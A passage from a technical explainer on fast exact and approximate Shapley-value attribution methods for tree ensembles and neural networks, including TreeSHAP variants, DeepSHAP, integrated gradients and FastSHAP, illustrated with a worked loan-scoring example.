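For the leaf that pays 40, both features have o = 1 and z = ½. The list changes as follows.

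| Step | w₀ | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | | |
| EXTEND with the job | ¼ | ½ | |
| EXTEND with the payment record | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| UNWIND the job | ¼ | ½ | |

The remaining weights add up to ¾, so the job receives ¾ · (1 − ½) · 40 = 15. The payment record receives the same amount. The tree's other two leaves have value 0, so they contribute nothing.

A leaf can affect the attributions of an applicant who never reaches it. Suppose another applicant has a steady job but a missed payment, so o is 0 for the payment record. Unwinding the record again leaves ¼ and ½, which sum to ¾, so the record contributes ¾ · (0 − ½) · 40 = −15. Unwinding the job leaves ¼ and 0, so the job contributes ¼ · ½ · 40 = 5. The two contributions add up to −10, the difference between this applicant's output of 0 and the tree's average of 10.

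### Running time

A path has at most D features, where D is the depth of the deepest tree, and unwinding one feature takes up to D steps, so each leaf takes about D² steps. The whole ensemble takes O(TLD²) time. For 1,000 full trees of depth 10 and 100 features, TLD² is about 10⁸, while TL·2ᴹ is about 10³⁶. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction of an XGBoost model of this size took 0.08 seconds.

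The popular boosted-tree libraries XGBoost and LightGBM have adopted TreeSHAP. The algorithm can also compute pairwise interaction values by running once with a second feature fixed as present and once with that feature fixed as absent.

TreeSHAP's speed depends on explaining the sum of the trees' outputs. A boosted classifier usually adds up log-odds and converts the total to a probability at the end, so its TreeSHAP values are normally in log-odds. The same paper reports log-odds attributions for a model that predicted whether people earned at least $50,000.

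### Shapley values as an integral

Newer algorithms handle coalition sizes differently. If each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, all orders of arrival are equally likely, so a feature's expected contribution on arrival is its Shapley value. When a feature arrives at time p, each of the others is already present with probability p, independently of the rest. We can therefore calculate the feature's average contribution for a fixed p, then average over all p from 0 to 1. This approach dates to 1972 work by the game theorist Guillermo Owen.

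For a leaf, the average at a fixed p is a simple product, because each feature on the path multiplies the coalition's weight by o or z:

φᵢ = (leaf value) · (oᵢ − zᵢ) · ∫₀¹ Π over j ≠ i of ( p·oⱼ + (1 − p)·zⱼ ) dp

The integrand is a polynomial in p. For the job in the loan example, it is 40 · ½ · (p + (1 − p)/2) = 10 + 10p. This rises from 10 at p = 0, the job's contribution to an empty coalition, to 20 at p = 1, its contribution when the payment record is certain to be present. Integrating over p gives the average, 15. Setting p = ½ instead of integrating gives the Banzhaf value.

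### Linear TreeSHAP and rounding errors

Linear TreeSHAP, which Yu, Bifet and colleagues published in 2022, uses a related polynomial whose coefficients group coalitions by size. It adds up the polynomials of all the leaves below a split before converting them to Shapley values. The polynomials can have different degrees, so it first pads the lower-degree ones with null players, which changes no attribution. Converting many leaves at once reduces the time per tree from O(LD²) to O(LD).

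The conversion is numerically unstable. The algorithm stores each polynomial as its values at a set of points, and recovering the coefficient for each size requires inverting a matrix. Li, Yu and Low (2026) point out in *TreeGrad-Ranker* that for real-valued points, the matrix's condition number, which measures how much the inversion can magnify rounding errors, grows exponentially with depth and is above 100,000 at depth 20. They tried placing the points around a circle in the complex plane, which makes the matrix perfectly conditioned, but in deep trees some numbers became too small for the computer to represent.

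The original TreeSHAP has a milder form of the problem. It subtracts nearly equal numbers, which leaves few correct digits. In tests for *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) found that the original algorithm's attributions became unstable in trees deeper than 32 levels.

### Evaluating the integral at a few points

Li and colleagues' TreeGrad-Shap, released in February 2026, avoids the inversion by computing the integral directly. It uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which replaces an integral with a weighted average of the integrand at a few chosen points. With n points, the result is exact for any polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1. A path with d different features gives a polynomial of degree at most d − 1, so d/2 points, rounded up, are enough. The loan tree's paths have at most two features, so they need only one point, p = ½, where 10 + 10p is 15.

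One pass through the tree gives every feature's average contribution at one value of p, so the total time is again O(LD) per tree. Every factor in the product lies between 0 and 1, and no step magnifies the rounding errors. In experiments, Linear TreeSHAP's error was up to 10¹⁵ times larger than this method's.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP, released in May 2026, uses the same calculation for SHAP values but always uses eight points, regardless of tree depth. These give exact values for paths with up to 16 different features and approximate values for longer paths. Wettenstein and colleagues found the approximation error too small to matter in the single-precision numbers that XGBoost returns. One of their models had a path with 48 features, which needs 24 points for an exact answer, but a Python version with eight points agreed with TreeGrad-Shap to within 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

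This result is empirical, and it can fail on an artificial tree. If almost no training rows took the same branch as the applicant at any of 48 features, the integrand would be close to p⁴⁷, and eight points would underestimate its integral by about 2%. This can't happen in a trained tree, because every leaf must contain at least one training row. With a million rows, a path with 48 features must keep about three-quarters of the remaining rows per feature on average, which makes the polynomial much smoother.

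A fixed number of points also suits modern processors, which can apply one instruction to several numbers at once. In 12 tests with XGBoost models, Quadrature-TreeSHAP ran 1.06 to 10.59 times faster than TreeSHAP on a CPU, with a median of 3.84. The smallest gain was on a small model of Californian house prices, where both methods took about 3 milliseconds. The largest was on an image classifier with trees up to 52 levels deep, where the time for 1,000 predictions fell from 8.3 to 0.8 seconds.

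GPUTreeSHAP, the earlier program for graphics processors, runs the original algorithm on many root-to-leaf paths in parallel. It has to pack paths of similar length together to use the processor fully, and it can't handle trees deeper than 32 levels. Quadrature-TreeSHAP needs no packing because every path uses the same eight points, and it was 1.84 to 6.95 times faster than GPUTreeSHAP.

Wettenstein and colleagues merged their CPU code into XGBoost as a replacement for TreeSHAP and said it would appear in the release after 3.2.0. That release, version 3.3.0, is dated 17 June 2026, and its announcement cites their paper (XGBoost, 2026). The commands are unchanged. The SHAP package calls XGBoost's own code for path-dependent values, so its users get the faster algorithm by upgrading XGBoost. The GPU version followed, and Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *QuadraSHAP* that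 XGBoost 3.4.1 uses it.

### Woodelf's lookup tables

Quadrature reduces the computation for each prediction. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) presents Woodelf, an algorithm that instead does most of its computation before processing any prediction. Woodelf compares the applicant's answers along a path with those of a background row to determine which features must be known, and which must be absent, for the case to reach the leaf.

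Suppose a leaf has value *c*, and reaching it requires *a* features to be known and *b* to be absent. Each feature that must be known then gets *c*/(*a* · C(*a*+*b*, *a*)), and each that must be absent gets −*c*/(*b* · C(*a*+*b*, *b*)), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For the loan applicant and the leaf with value 40, there are four possible background rows.

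| Background row | Features that must be known | Job gets | Payment record gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| job, clean record | none | 0 | 0 |
| job, missed payment | payment record | 0 | 40 |
| no job, clean record | job | 40 | 0 |
| no job, missed payment | both | 20 | 20 |

The rows are equally common, so both averages are 15. The frequencies can come from a background dataset or from the tree's training counts, so the same program computes both interventional and path-dependent values.

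Many people give the same pattern of answers along a path, so Woodelf calculates the contributions for each pattern once and stores them in a table. Explaining another person's prediction then takes little computation, but the tables grow quickly with depth. At each split, the feature may need to be known, need to be absent, or make no difference, so a path with D splits has 3ᴰ combinations, or 729 at depth 6 and about 43 million at depth 16. The method works best for shallow trees and large numbers of predictions.

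Nadel and Wettenstein tested Woodelf on a network-intrusion data set with about 3 million rows to explain, using 100 trees of depth 6. Computing path-dependent values took 51 minutes with the SHAP package, 373 seconds with FastTreeSHAP v2, and 96 seconds with Woodelf. FastTreeSHAP v2 is an earlier method that also precomputes tables. On a graphics processor, Woodelf took 3.3 seconds and GPUTreeSHAP took 7.9 seconds. GPUTreeSHAP was faster on a smaller fraud data set, where it took 0.9 seconds and Woodelf took 3.3 seconds.

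Woodelf's advantage was larger for interventional values with a background of 4.9 million rows. It took 162 seconds on a CPU, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method.

### QuadraSHAP and very deep trees

QuadraSHAP applies the quadrature formula to any model that is a sum of products, each with one factor per feature. For trees, it evaluates the same polynomials as TreeGrad-Shap and Quadrature-TreeSHAP, and by default it uses enough points for an exact answer. Mohammadi and colleagues also derived an error bound that the program can use to calculate, before it starts, how many points will guarantee a requested accuracy.

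This matters most outside tree models, where a product can have far more factors. One test of QuadraSHAP used a Cox model with 396,065 features, which predicts survival by multiplying a patient's risk by one factor per feature. The exact calculation needed 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of one in a million reduced this to at most 53 points and 0.36 seconds. QuadraSHAP can also explain a logistic regression's odds, which are a product of factors.

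Mohammadi and colleagues tested TreeSHAP, Linear TreeSHAP and QuadraSHAP on five random forests that classified texts. Four of the forests had trees up to 100 levels deep. On these, TreeSHAP's attributions missed the required total by about a billion, even though a classifier's probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Linear TreeSHAP missed it by at least 10¹⁸⁶, while QuadraSHAP was accurate to within 10⁻¹³. TreeSHAP had no such failure on the fifth forest, whose trees were at most 20 levels deep.

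The following table compares the methods for path-dependent values. The speeds come from different models and computers, so they can be used to compare each method with TreeSHAP but not to rank the methods.

| Method | Speed relative to TreeSHAP on a CPU | Effect of depth on the work | Numerical stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | 1 | D² steps per leaf | unstable beyond about depth 32 |
| Linear TreeSHAP | 4 to 20 times | D steps per leaf | errors grow exponentially with depth |
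| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | 1.06 to 10.59 times | eight points at any depth | stable in a model of depth 52 |
| Woodelf | 25 to 32 times | tables grow as 3ᴰ | tested at depth 6 |
| QuadraSHAP | 7 to 30 times | one point per two features on the path | stable at depth 100 |

QuadraSHAP was also faster than XGBoost's Quadrature-TreeSHAP in 17 of 18 GPU tests, by a factor of about 5 on average. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the difference to implementation, because the two methods do essentially the same arithmetic. QuadraSHAP keeps the tree in GPU memory between calls, while XGBoost prepares and transfers it again for every call. The gap was largest for a single tree with 16,384 leaves. XGBoost was about level or slightly ahead when explaining 64 predictions at once with a forest of 32 small trees.

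XGBoost's default maximum depth is 6, so most of its users were never near the depths at which TreeSHAP fails. Random forests are more exposed because people often grow their trees much deeper. Users can test for the problem by comparing the sum of the attributions with the prediction minus the average prediction. A large mismatch is a clear sign of rounding errors in TreeSHAP, whereas in permutation sampling the totals always match.

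## Path-dependent and interventional TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP has two modes, each of which computes exact Shapley values for a different value function. To handle absent features, the path-dependent mode uses the tree's training counts, as described in the previous section, while the interventional mode uses a background dataset. In the loan-score example the features are independent, so both modes give the job and the payment record 15 points each. When features are correlated, the feature ranked most important can differ between the two modes.

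### What the path-dependent mode computes

The path-dependent recursion does not generally compute the model's conditional expectation given the known features, although Lundberg and colleagues presented it in 2018 as a way to do so. Van den Broeck and colleagues demonstrate the problem with six rows of data on two yes/no features, and credit online discussions with spotting it. With labels from the loan example, the rows are as follows.

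| Steady job | Clean payment record | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 2 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | 2 |

Suppose a tree splits first on whether an applicant has a job, and we know only that the applicant has missed a payment. Three of the six applicants have missed one, and two of those three have no job, so the conditional expectation gives the no-job branch a weight of ⅔. The recursion gives it ½, because half of the applicants who reach the job split have no job. The missed payment doesn't affect this weight because the tree tests the payment record further down.

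The error carries over to the attributions. For example, an applicant with both a steady job and a clean record gets the 40 points that the loan tree adds for the combination.

| | Path-dependent | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with nothing known | 13⅓ | 13⅓ | 13⅓ |
| Value with job known | 26⅔ | 20 | 26⅔ |
| Value with payment record known | 20 | 20 | 26⅔ |
| Value with both known | 40 | 40 | 40 |
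| **Attribution to job** | 16⅔ | 13⅓ | 13⅓ |
| **Attribution to payment record** | 10 | 13⅓ | 13⅓ |

The path-dependent mode uses the conditional value for the job, which the tree tests first, and the interventional value for the payment record. If the tree tested the payment record first, every applicant would still get the same score, but the two path-dependent attributions would swap. Six million rows in the same proportions would give the same numbers, so the dependence on test order isn't a sampling error.

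Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, call this the path dependency issue. To address it, they approximate the model with a small tree and train a classifier at each split to predict the branch from the known features. This gives better, but not exact, estimates of the conditional expectation.

The path-dependent mode is fast even though computing exact conditional SHAP values from data rows is hard, because the mode solves an easier problem. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that no modification of the mode can compute those values in polynomial time unless P = NP.

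Unlike the conditional value function, the path-dependent mode also gives zero attribution to any feature that no tree splits on, even if it is correlated with a feature that the trees use.

### Two trees for the same function

In the loan tree the two features are interchangeable, so neither should rank above the other. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example without that symmetry. The model in this example makes a prediction from a point's horizontal coordinate, x1, and vertical coordinate, x2, in a square.

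| Region | Share of training rows | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 33% | 2.03 |
| Bottom right | 1% | 2.03 |
| Top left | 27% | 1 |
| Top right | 39% | 2 |

Tree 1 splits on x2 first and then divides only the top half by x1. Tree 2 splits on x1 first and then divides both halves by x2. The two trees give the same prediction for every point. In the top left region the prediction is 1 and the average is 1.740, so the attributions for x1 and x2 sum to −0.740. In the conditional column below, knowing a coordinate means knowing which half of the square the point is in.

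| | Path-dependent, Tree 1 | Path-dependent, Tree 2 | Interventional, both trees | Conditional, both trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with x1 known | 1.350 | 1.567 | 1.350 | 1.567 |
| Value with x2 known | 1.591 | 1.400 | 1.400 | 1.591 |
| **Attribution to x1** | −0.490 | −0.287 | −0.395 | −0.382 |
| **Attribution to x2** | −0.250 | −0.453 | −0.345 | −0.358 |

The path-dependent mode ranks x1 first for Tree 1 and x2 first for Tree 2. The interventional values depend only on the model's outputs and the data, so they are the same for both trees, with x1 slightly ahead. As in the loan example, the path-dependent mode uses the conditional value for the feature at the top of the tree and the interventional value for the other feature.

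The two trees are almost equally good by the measures that training algorithms use to choose splits. These measures, such as Gini impurity and variance, are lower when each group is more uniform. After the first split, the weighted Gini impurity is 0.319 for Tree 1 and 0.317 for Tree 2, and the weighted variance is 0.160 and 0.158. A slightly different training sample could therefore reverse the ranking for the 27% of points in the top left region, with almost no change in the predictions.

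### One background row and one leaf

The interventional mode compares the applicant with one background row at a time. For each row, a coalition's value is the model's output when the features in the coalition take the applicant's values and the rest take the row's values.

As before, we treat each leaf as a separate game. A case must pass every test on the path to reach the leaf. If the applicant's value and the row's value for a feature both pass, that feature is a null player. If both values fail for any feature, no hybrid can reach the leaf, and all attributions from that leaf are zero. Otherwise, let a be the number of features for which only the applicant's value passes, and b the number for which only the row's value passes. A hybrid reaches the leaf only when all a features are known and all b features are absent.

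Now let these a + b features enter in a random order. One of the a features earns the leaf value only if it completes the set before any of the b features enters. The other a − 1 must come before it, in any of (a − 1)! sequences, and the b features must come after it, in any of b! sequences. There are (a + b)! orders in all, so the feature's share of the leaf value is

(a − 1)! · b! / (a + b)!

One of the b features changes the output only if it enters after all of the a features and before the rest of the b features. There are a! · (b − 1)! such orders. In each of them, its arrival takes the hybrid away from the leaf, so its share is negative:

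−a! · (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

These are the amounts that Woodelf stores in its tables, written with factorials. The paper that introduced the interventional mode described the algorithm without a proof, and Laberge and Pequignot later gave the first complete proof.

Suppose the applicant has a job but a missed payment, and the background row has a clean record but no job. The loan tree adds 0 points for both. For the leaf worth 40 points, a and b are both 1, so the job gets 20 and the payment record gets −20. These sum to zero, as efficiency requires, but each is nonzero because a hybrid with the applicant's job and the row's payment record would earn the 40 points.

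The program follows the applicant and the background row down the tree together, without building the hybrids. It takes both branches only when the two separate on a feature for the first time. If they separate on that feature again further down, it follows whichever of the two supplied the feature's value earlier on the path. One pass through the tree is enough for each background row.

Laberge and Pequignot extended the method to categorical features encoded as several yes/no columns, treating each feature's columns as a single player. Many analysts instead add up the columns' separate attributions, but Filom and colleagues point out that this sum doesn't generally equal the original feature's attribution.

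### The size of the background dataset

The running time of the interventional mode is proportional to the number of background rows, but the standard error is inversely proportional only to its square root. For the job in the loan example, the standard error is 1.7 points with 100 random rows, 0.5 with 1,000 and 0.17 with 10,000. Filom and colleagues considered a few hundred rows too few and used at least 1,000 in their own comparisons. They report that the paper that introduced this mode used only 200 rows in its experiments, and that the SHAP documentation recommended between 100 and 1,000.

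CatBoost, another boosted-tree library, builds trees that need much less computation for large backgrounds. Its trees are symmetric, meaning every split at a given level uses the same feature and threshold. Applicants who reach the same leaf therefore have the same result on every test in the tree, so they get the same interventional attributions from that tree. This isn't true of ordinary trees such as Tree 1, where the bottom half of the square is a single leaf but its left and right sides get different interventional attributions.

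For a symmetric tree, the calculation needs only the leaf values and the share of training rows in each leaf. Filom and colleagues compute the attributions for every leaf once and store them in tables. Explaining a prediction then takes one lookup per tree and gives the same result as using the whole training set as the background.

They tested this on a CatBoost model with 1,000 trees and 10 million training rows. Building the tables took 51 seconds on a single thread, and the tables occupied 32 megabytes. Explaining 100 predictions then took 0.07 seconds. In theory, building the tables takes about six times as much work with each extra level of tree depth, so the method suits shallow trees. CatBoost's documentation recommends depths of 6 to 10.

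### Eject

In *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) object that both modes can credit a feature that the tree never tested for a given applicant. In the original loan example, the job split sends an applicant with a clean record but no job straight to a leaf worth 0. Both modes still give the payment record 5 points and the job −15, because a clean record raises the expected score when the job is unknown.

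Their alternative, Eject, assigns a value to every split as well as every leaf, such as the average outcome of the training rows that reached it. To value a coalition, it follows the applicant's path until it meets a split on an absent feature, then returns the value at that split, so branches off the applicant's path have no effect. In this example, the payment record gets zero and the job gets −10.

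The choice can change an explanation substantially. For one patient in a breast-cancer data set, Campbell and colleagues found that the most influential feature under TreeSHAP received very little credit under Eject. Two other features had large Eject values and moderate TreeSHAP values with the opposite sign.

However, Eject depends on the tree's structure even when the features are independent. For an applicant with a job and a clean record, it returns 10 with nothing known, 20 with only the job known, 10 with only the payment record known, and 40 with both. The job therefore gets 20 points and the payment record gets 10. If the tree tested the payment record first, these amounts would swap, but both TreeSHAP modes give 15 to each feature in either order. Filom and colleagues proved the same point with two trees that had identical outputs and identical impurity measures. Eject can describe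 the sequence of tests a particular tree applied, but it is a poor choice for comparing models that might compute the same outputs in different ways.

### Defaults and when they matter

The SHAP package has long used the interventional mode when the user supplies a background dataset and the path-dependent mode otherwise, a default that current versions call "auto". An analyst can therefore change the value function by supplying or omitting the background dataset. shapiq, another Python library, defaults to the path-dependent mode.

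The two modes agree, apart from sampling error, when the features are independent. They also agree when each tree tests only one feature and the background is the training set, because no path then contains a second feature that could be correlated with the first. They can differ when a path tests several correlated features.

In practice the difference may be small. Campbell and colleagues compared the modes on gene-expression data, a health survey and simulated data, including one simulation in which every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5. They found that the two modes differed much less from each other than either did from Eject. Their models contained at least 100 trees, and averaging over many different split orders may have cancelled much of the effect.

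The choice between the two modes matters more for a model with few trees, or when two correlated features have similar attributions and the user needs to know which ranks first. It also matters when an analyst compares a model with a retrained version, because retraining can change the order of the splits. With the interventional mode and the same background rows, any change in the attributions comes from a change in the model's outputs.

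## Neural networks: DeepSHAP, gradient methods and trained explainers

TreeSHAP is fast because each leaf of a tree depends on only a few features. Neural networks lack this structure. An image classifier that divides a picture into 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ coalitions of patches, and every unit in its later layers may depend on all the patches. Two approaches avoid searching through coalitions for each new input. One passes attributions backwards through the network's layers, and the other trains a second network to output them.

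### DeepSHAP's backward pass

DeepSHAP adapts DeepLIFT, which works backward through a network, comparing its activations with those for a reference input. For each connection between two units, DeepSHAP computes a multiplier, which is the first unit's contribution to the second divided by the first unit's change from the reference. Using a chain rule, it multiplies these values along each path from a feature to the output and adds the products across paths. The feature's attribution is this sum times the feature's change from the reference.

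Lundberg and Lee defined the multipliers using the Shapley values of each small component. These values are easy to compute for linear layers, max-pooling and activation functions with a single input.

For the one-unit network y = max(0, 2·x1 + x2 − 1), with reference (0,0) and input (1,1), the sum inside the brackets rises from −1 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 2, so the activation's multiplier is ⅔. The weighted sum's multipliers are 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, which gives attributions of 2·⅔ ≈ 1.33 and 1·⅔ ≈ 0.67. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5.

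| Order of entry | x1 adds | x2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1 |
| x2, x1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both pairs add up to 2, so checking the total doesn't reveal the error. The output stays at zero until the sum passes zero, so if x2 enters first, it raises the sum only from −1 to 0 and adds nothing. The backward rule doesn't account for this because it uses only the start and end points, and so treats the output as rising at a steady ⅔ per unit.

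Chen, Lundberg and Lee describe the approximation in game-theoretic terms in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. DeepLIFT's basic rule, Rescale, treats all the inputs to a unit as one player and divides that player's Shapley value among the inputs in proportion to their contributions to the sum. A second rule, RevealCancel, groups the inputs into two players, those that raise the sum and those that lower it.

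The difference matters when inputs cancel. For y = max(0, x1 − x2), with the same reference and input, the exact values are 0.5 and −0.5. Rescale gives zero to both because the sum hasn't changed, while RevealCancel gives the exact values. RevealCancel doesn't help in the first example, where both inputs raise the sum. Using more groups would improve the approximation, but the computation grows exponentially with their number.

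### How the error grows with depth

Sundararajan and Najmi object that applying Shapley values layer by layer makes the attributions depend on how the network arranges its calculation. The earlier game, which awards 60 points only when all three features are present, illustrates this. A single unit can compute the score as 60·max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 2). With a reference of (0,0,0), DeepSHAP correctly gives each feature 20 points.

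A two-layer network can compute the same function by first computing h = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and then 60·max(0, h + x3 − 1). For this network, DeepSHAP divides the 60 points equally between h and x3, then divides h's share equally between x1 and x2. The attributions are therefore 15 for x1, 15 for x2 and 30 for x3, although the two networks give the same output whenever all inputs are between 0 and 1.

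Each additional layer of this kind halves the shares of the features below it. In a chain that combines ten features one at a time, each feature should get 10% of the total, but DeepSHAP gives 50% to the last and about 0.2% to each of the first two. Trained networks don't usually have such a regular structure, but nothing in the method limits the error. The error disappears if every layer is linear.

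### Averaging over background rows

The original DeepSHAP used the average input as its reference, which adds an error when the network is nonlinear. Chen, Lundberg and Lee removed this error by running the method once for each background row and averaging the attributions. This works because an interventional Shapley value is the average of the Shapley values computed with each background row as the baseline.

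For yes/no features, a network can compute the loan score as 10 + 40·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + 20·x3. The average applicant, (½, ½, ½), scores 20, but the average score is 30. Using that applicant as the reference gives attributions of 20, 20 and 10. If we use each of the eight possible applicants as a reference and average the attributions, we get the exact Shapley values, 15, 15 and 10.

A single reference can also hide the importance of features that match it. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained an image classifier's predictions using an all-black reference image. Dark pixels received little attribution, even when the object was black, because they hardly differed from the reference. With 1,000 random training images as references, dark pixels received much more.

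Their version also works for a series of different models. In their example, a bank's model uses a fraud score and a credit score from two other companies. The bank attributes its prediction to the two scores and sends each company the amount for its score. Each company then divides that amount among its own inputs, using the same ratio rule. All three must use the same background cases, but none has to share its model, whereas KernelSHAP would need access to the whole chain.

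In a simulation with 22 features, DeepSHAP took several orders of magnitude less time than KernelSHAP. When Chen, Lundberg and Lee replaced the values of the five features that had the largest attributions, the prediction changed about as much as it did with the best slower methods. This test shows that DeepSHAP found influential features, but it doesn't measure how close its attributions were to the exact Shapley values.

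### Gradients and the Aumann–Shapley value

Another way to explain a network is to follow its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline r to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the feature's total change:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( r + α·(x − r) ) dα

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, averaged this quantity over baselines from the training data and called the result expected gradients, which is the basis of GradientSHAP. Each draw picks a random background row and a random point on the line between that row and the input, then computes the gradient at that point. Averaging many draws estimates both the integral and the average over rows.

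Integrated gradients computes the Aumann–Shapley value rather than the ordinary Shapley value. Economists developed the Aumann–Shapley value for sharing the cost of continuous quantities. Suppose we split every feature into many small steps and treat each step as a separate player. As the steps shrink, nearly all orders of entry stay close to the straight line from the baseline to the input, and the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps approaches that feature's Aumann–Shapley value.

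In the one-unit example, the output is flat for the first third of the line and has gradients of 2 and 1 for the rest. Integrated gradients therefore gives 1.33 and 0.67, the same as DeepSHAP. The two methods always agree for a single unit of this kind, and Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule approaches integrated gradients when the changes are small. DeepSHAP and integrated gradients can differ in deeper networks. In the 60-point game, integrated gradients gives each feature 20 points for both networks, because it depends only on the function, not on how the layers are arranged.

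Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved that the Aumann–Shapley value and the fixed-baseline Shapley value match for every input and baseline if and only if the function is the sum of a multilinear part, made of products of different features, and terms that each depend on one feature. The original loan formula has this form, so expected gradients gives 15, 15 and 10.

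The condition covers the function's behaviour at values that may never occur in the data. For yes/no inputs coded as 0 and 1, x1 + x1·x2 has the same outputs as max(0, 2·x1 + x2 − 1). But the two formulas differ at points in between, such as (½, ½), so integrated gradients gives them different attributions. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), it assigns 1.5 to x1 and 0.5 to x2 for the first formula, and about 1.33 and 0.67 for the second. This is a reason to be wary of gradient methods when features are yes/no.

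For continuous features, it is less clear whether integrated gradients or Shapley values are better. Sundararajan and Najmi compare them on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0,0) and input (5,1). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the second number, which limits the result. The Shapley values are ½ each (their paper mistakenly prints 2.5 and −1.5). For images, they note that the straight-line path used by integrated gradients passes through dimmer versions of the picture, while Shapley coalitions mix its pixels with black ones.

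Users can estimate the sampling error of expected gradients from the spread of the draws. In the one-unit example, the standard error for x1 is about 0.09 after 100 draws. This error is relative to 1.33, the value the estimate converges to, so more draws will not bring the estimate to 1.5.

### Training a network to produce the attributions

KernelSHAP solves a new regression for every prediction, even if it has already explained thousands of similar ones. A trained explainer does most of the work in advance. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network with weights θ to take an input x and output all its attributions φᵢ(x; θ). The training minimises the KernelSHAP regression error averaged over inputs:

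L(θ) = average over x and S of ( vₓ(S) − vₓ(∅) − Σ over i in S of φᵢ(x; θ) )²

Here vₓ(S) is the value of coalition S for input x, and the coalitions are drawn from the Shapley kernel. For a classifier, the loss also averages over the classes. Training uses only coalition values, so it needs no example Shapley values. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing the loss gives exact Shapley values for essentially every input, provided that each input's attributions sum to the difference between the values of the full and empty coalitions.

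To make them add up, FastSHAP spreads any shortfall equally:

corrected φᵢ = φᵢ + ( v(N) − v(∅) − Σ φⱼ ) / n

The same step turned 13, 13 and 8 into 15, 15 and 10 in the KernelSHAP regression for the loan applicant. The correction doesn't usually give the exact values, but it never increases the overall error. This is because it moves the estimates to the nearest set of attributions with the right total, and the true values have that total too.

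Computing the loss takes millions of coalition values, so averaging over background rows would be slow. Jethani and colleagues trained another network, called a surrogate, to predict the model's output when some features are hidden. Its input has a special mask value in place of each hidden feature. In the loan example, applicants with a steady job score 10, 30, 50 or 70 with equal probability. Given only the job, the surrogate minimizes its average squared error by predicting 40, which is the value of that coalition.

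By default, FastSHAP uses a surrogate model that would give the conditional value function if it were perfect. Its results can therefore differ from those of interventional methods, though FastSHAP can also use other value functions. Errors in the surrogate affect the attributions, and training the explainer better can't remove them.

### Speed and accuracy of FastSHAP

On three tabular data sets with 12 to 96 features, basic KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per prediction to match the accuracy of one pass through FastSHAP's explainer. Permutation sampling with reversed orders needed 200 to 500. Jethani and colleagues measured error against converged KernelSHAP estimates from the same surrogate, so the comparison leaves out the surrogate's own error.

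For images, the trade-off depends on how many predictions the user needs to explain. The table gives times in minutes. The last two rows, calculated from these times, show how many images the user must explain before the time saved makes up for the training time.

| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Training for FastSHAP | 694 | 146 |
| FastSHAP, 1,000 images | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| DeepSHAP, 1,000 images | 5.4 | 6.0 |
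| KernelSHAP, 1,000 images | 454 | 1,090 |
| Break-even with KernelSHAP | 1,500 images | 135 images |
| Break-even with DeepSHAP | 130,000 images | 25,000 images |

Exact Shapley values were infeasible to compute for these images, so Jethani and colleagues removed regions in order of importance and checked how quickly the predictions changed. FastSHAP did best on this test, but KernelSHAP with the same surrogate did better when they started from an empty image and added the most important regions first. Both methods estimate the same Shapley values, so the difference must come from estimation error in at least one of them. Jethani and colleagues also left out the sum correction for images, so those attributions need not add up to the change in the prediction.

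### Vision transformers

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) applied the method to networks that process an image as 196 patches. A transformer combines information from patches through attention, so excluding a patch from attention at every layer leaves it out of the prediction. The original classifier's predictions became unreliable when many patches were missing, so Covert, Kim and Lee fine-tuned it on images with random patches hidden and used the result as the surrogate.

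The ViT Shapley explainer started from an existing vision transformer and learned to output attributions for all classes at once. One pass through it was about as accurate as running KernelSHAP with 120,000 evaluations, compared with the SHAP package's default of 2,440 for 196 features.

They also proved that the training loss limits the error. For n features, the average distance between the estimated and exact attributions is at most

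√( 2·H·(L − L*) ), where H = 1 + ½ + … + 1/(n − 1).

L is the explainer's loss, and L* is the loss that exact Shapley values would produce. For 196 patches, H is about 5.9. The theorem justifies training on this loss, but users can't easily get an error estimate from it, because they don't know L*. Interactions between features mean that L* is rarely zero. For the loan applicant, L* is 16.7 because of the errors that remained in the KernelSHAP fit. A user who sees a loss of 20 but doesn't know L* can't tell how much of the loss comes from the explainer.

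### Learning from noisy estimates

In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) found a simpler way to train an explainer. They ran a fast, noisy estimator once for each training input and fitted a network to the results by ordinary regression. This works if the estimates are unbiased. For example, if one random order of entry gives the loan applicant's job 10 or 20 points with equal probability, the network can't predict which, so its best output is the average, 15.

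Noise slows training, but bias remains however many examples the network sees. Covert and colleagues confirmed this with SGD-Shapley, a biased estimator that led to poor explanations. KernelSHAP is also biased, but it worked well because its bias is small and shrinks as the sample grows.

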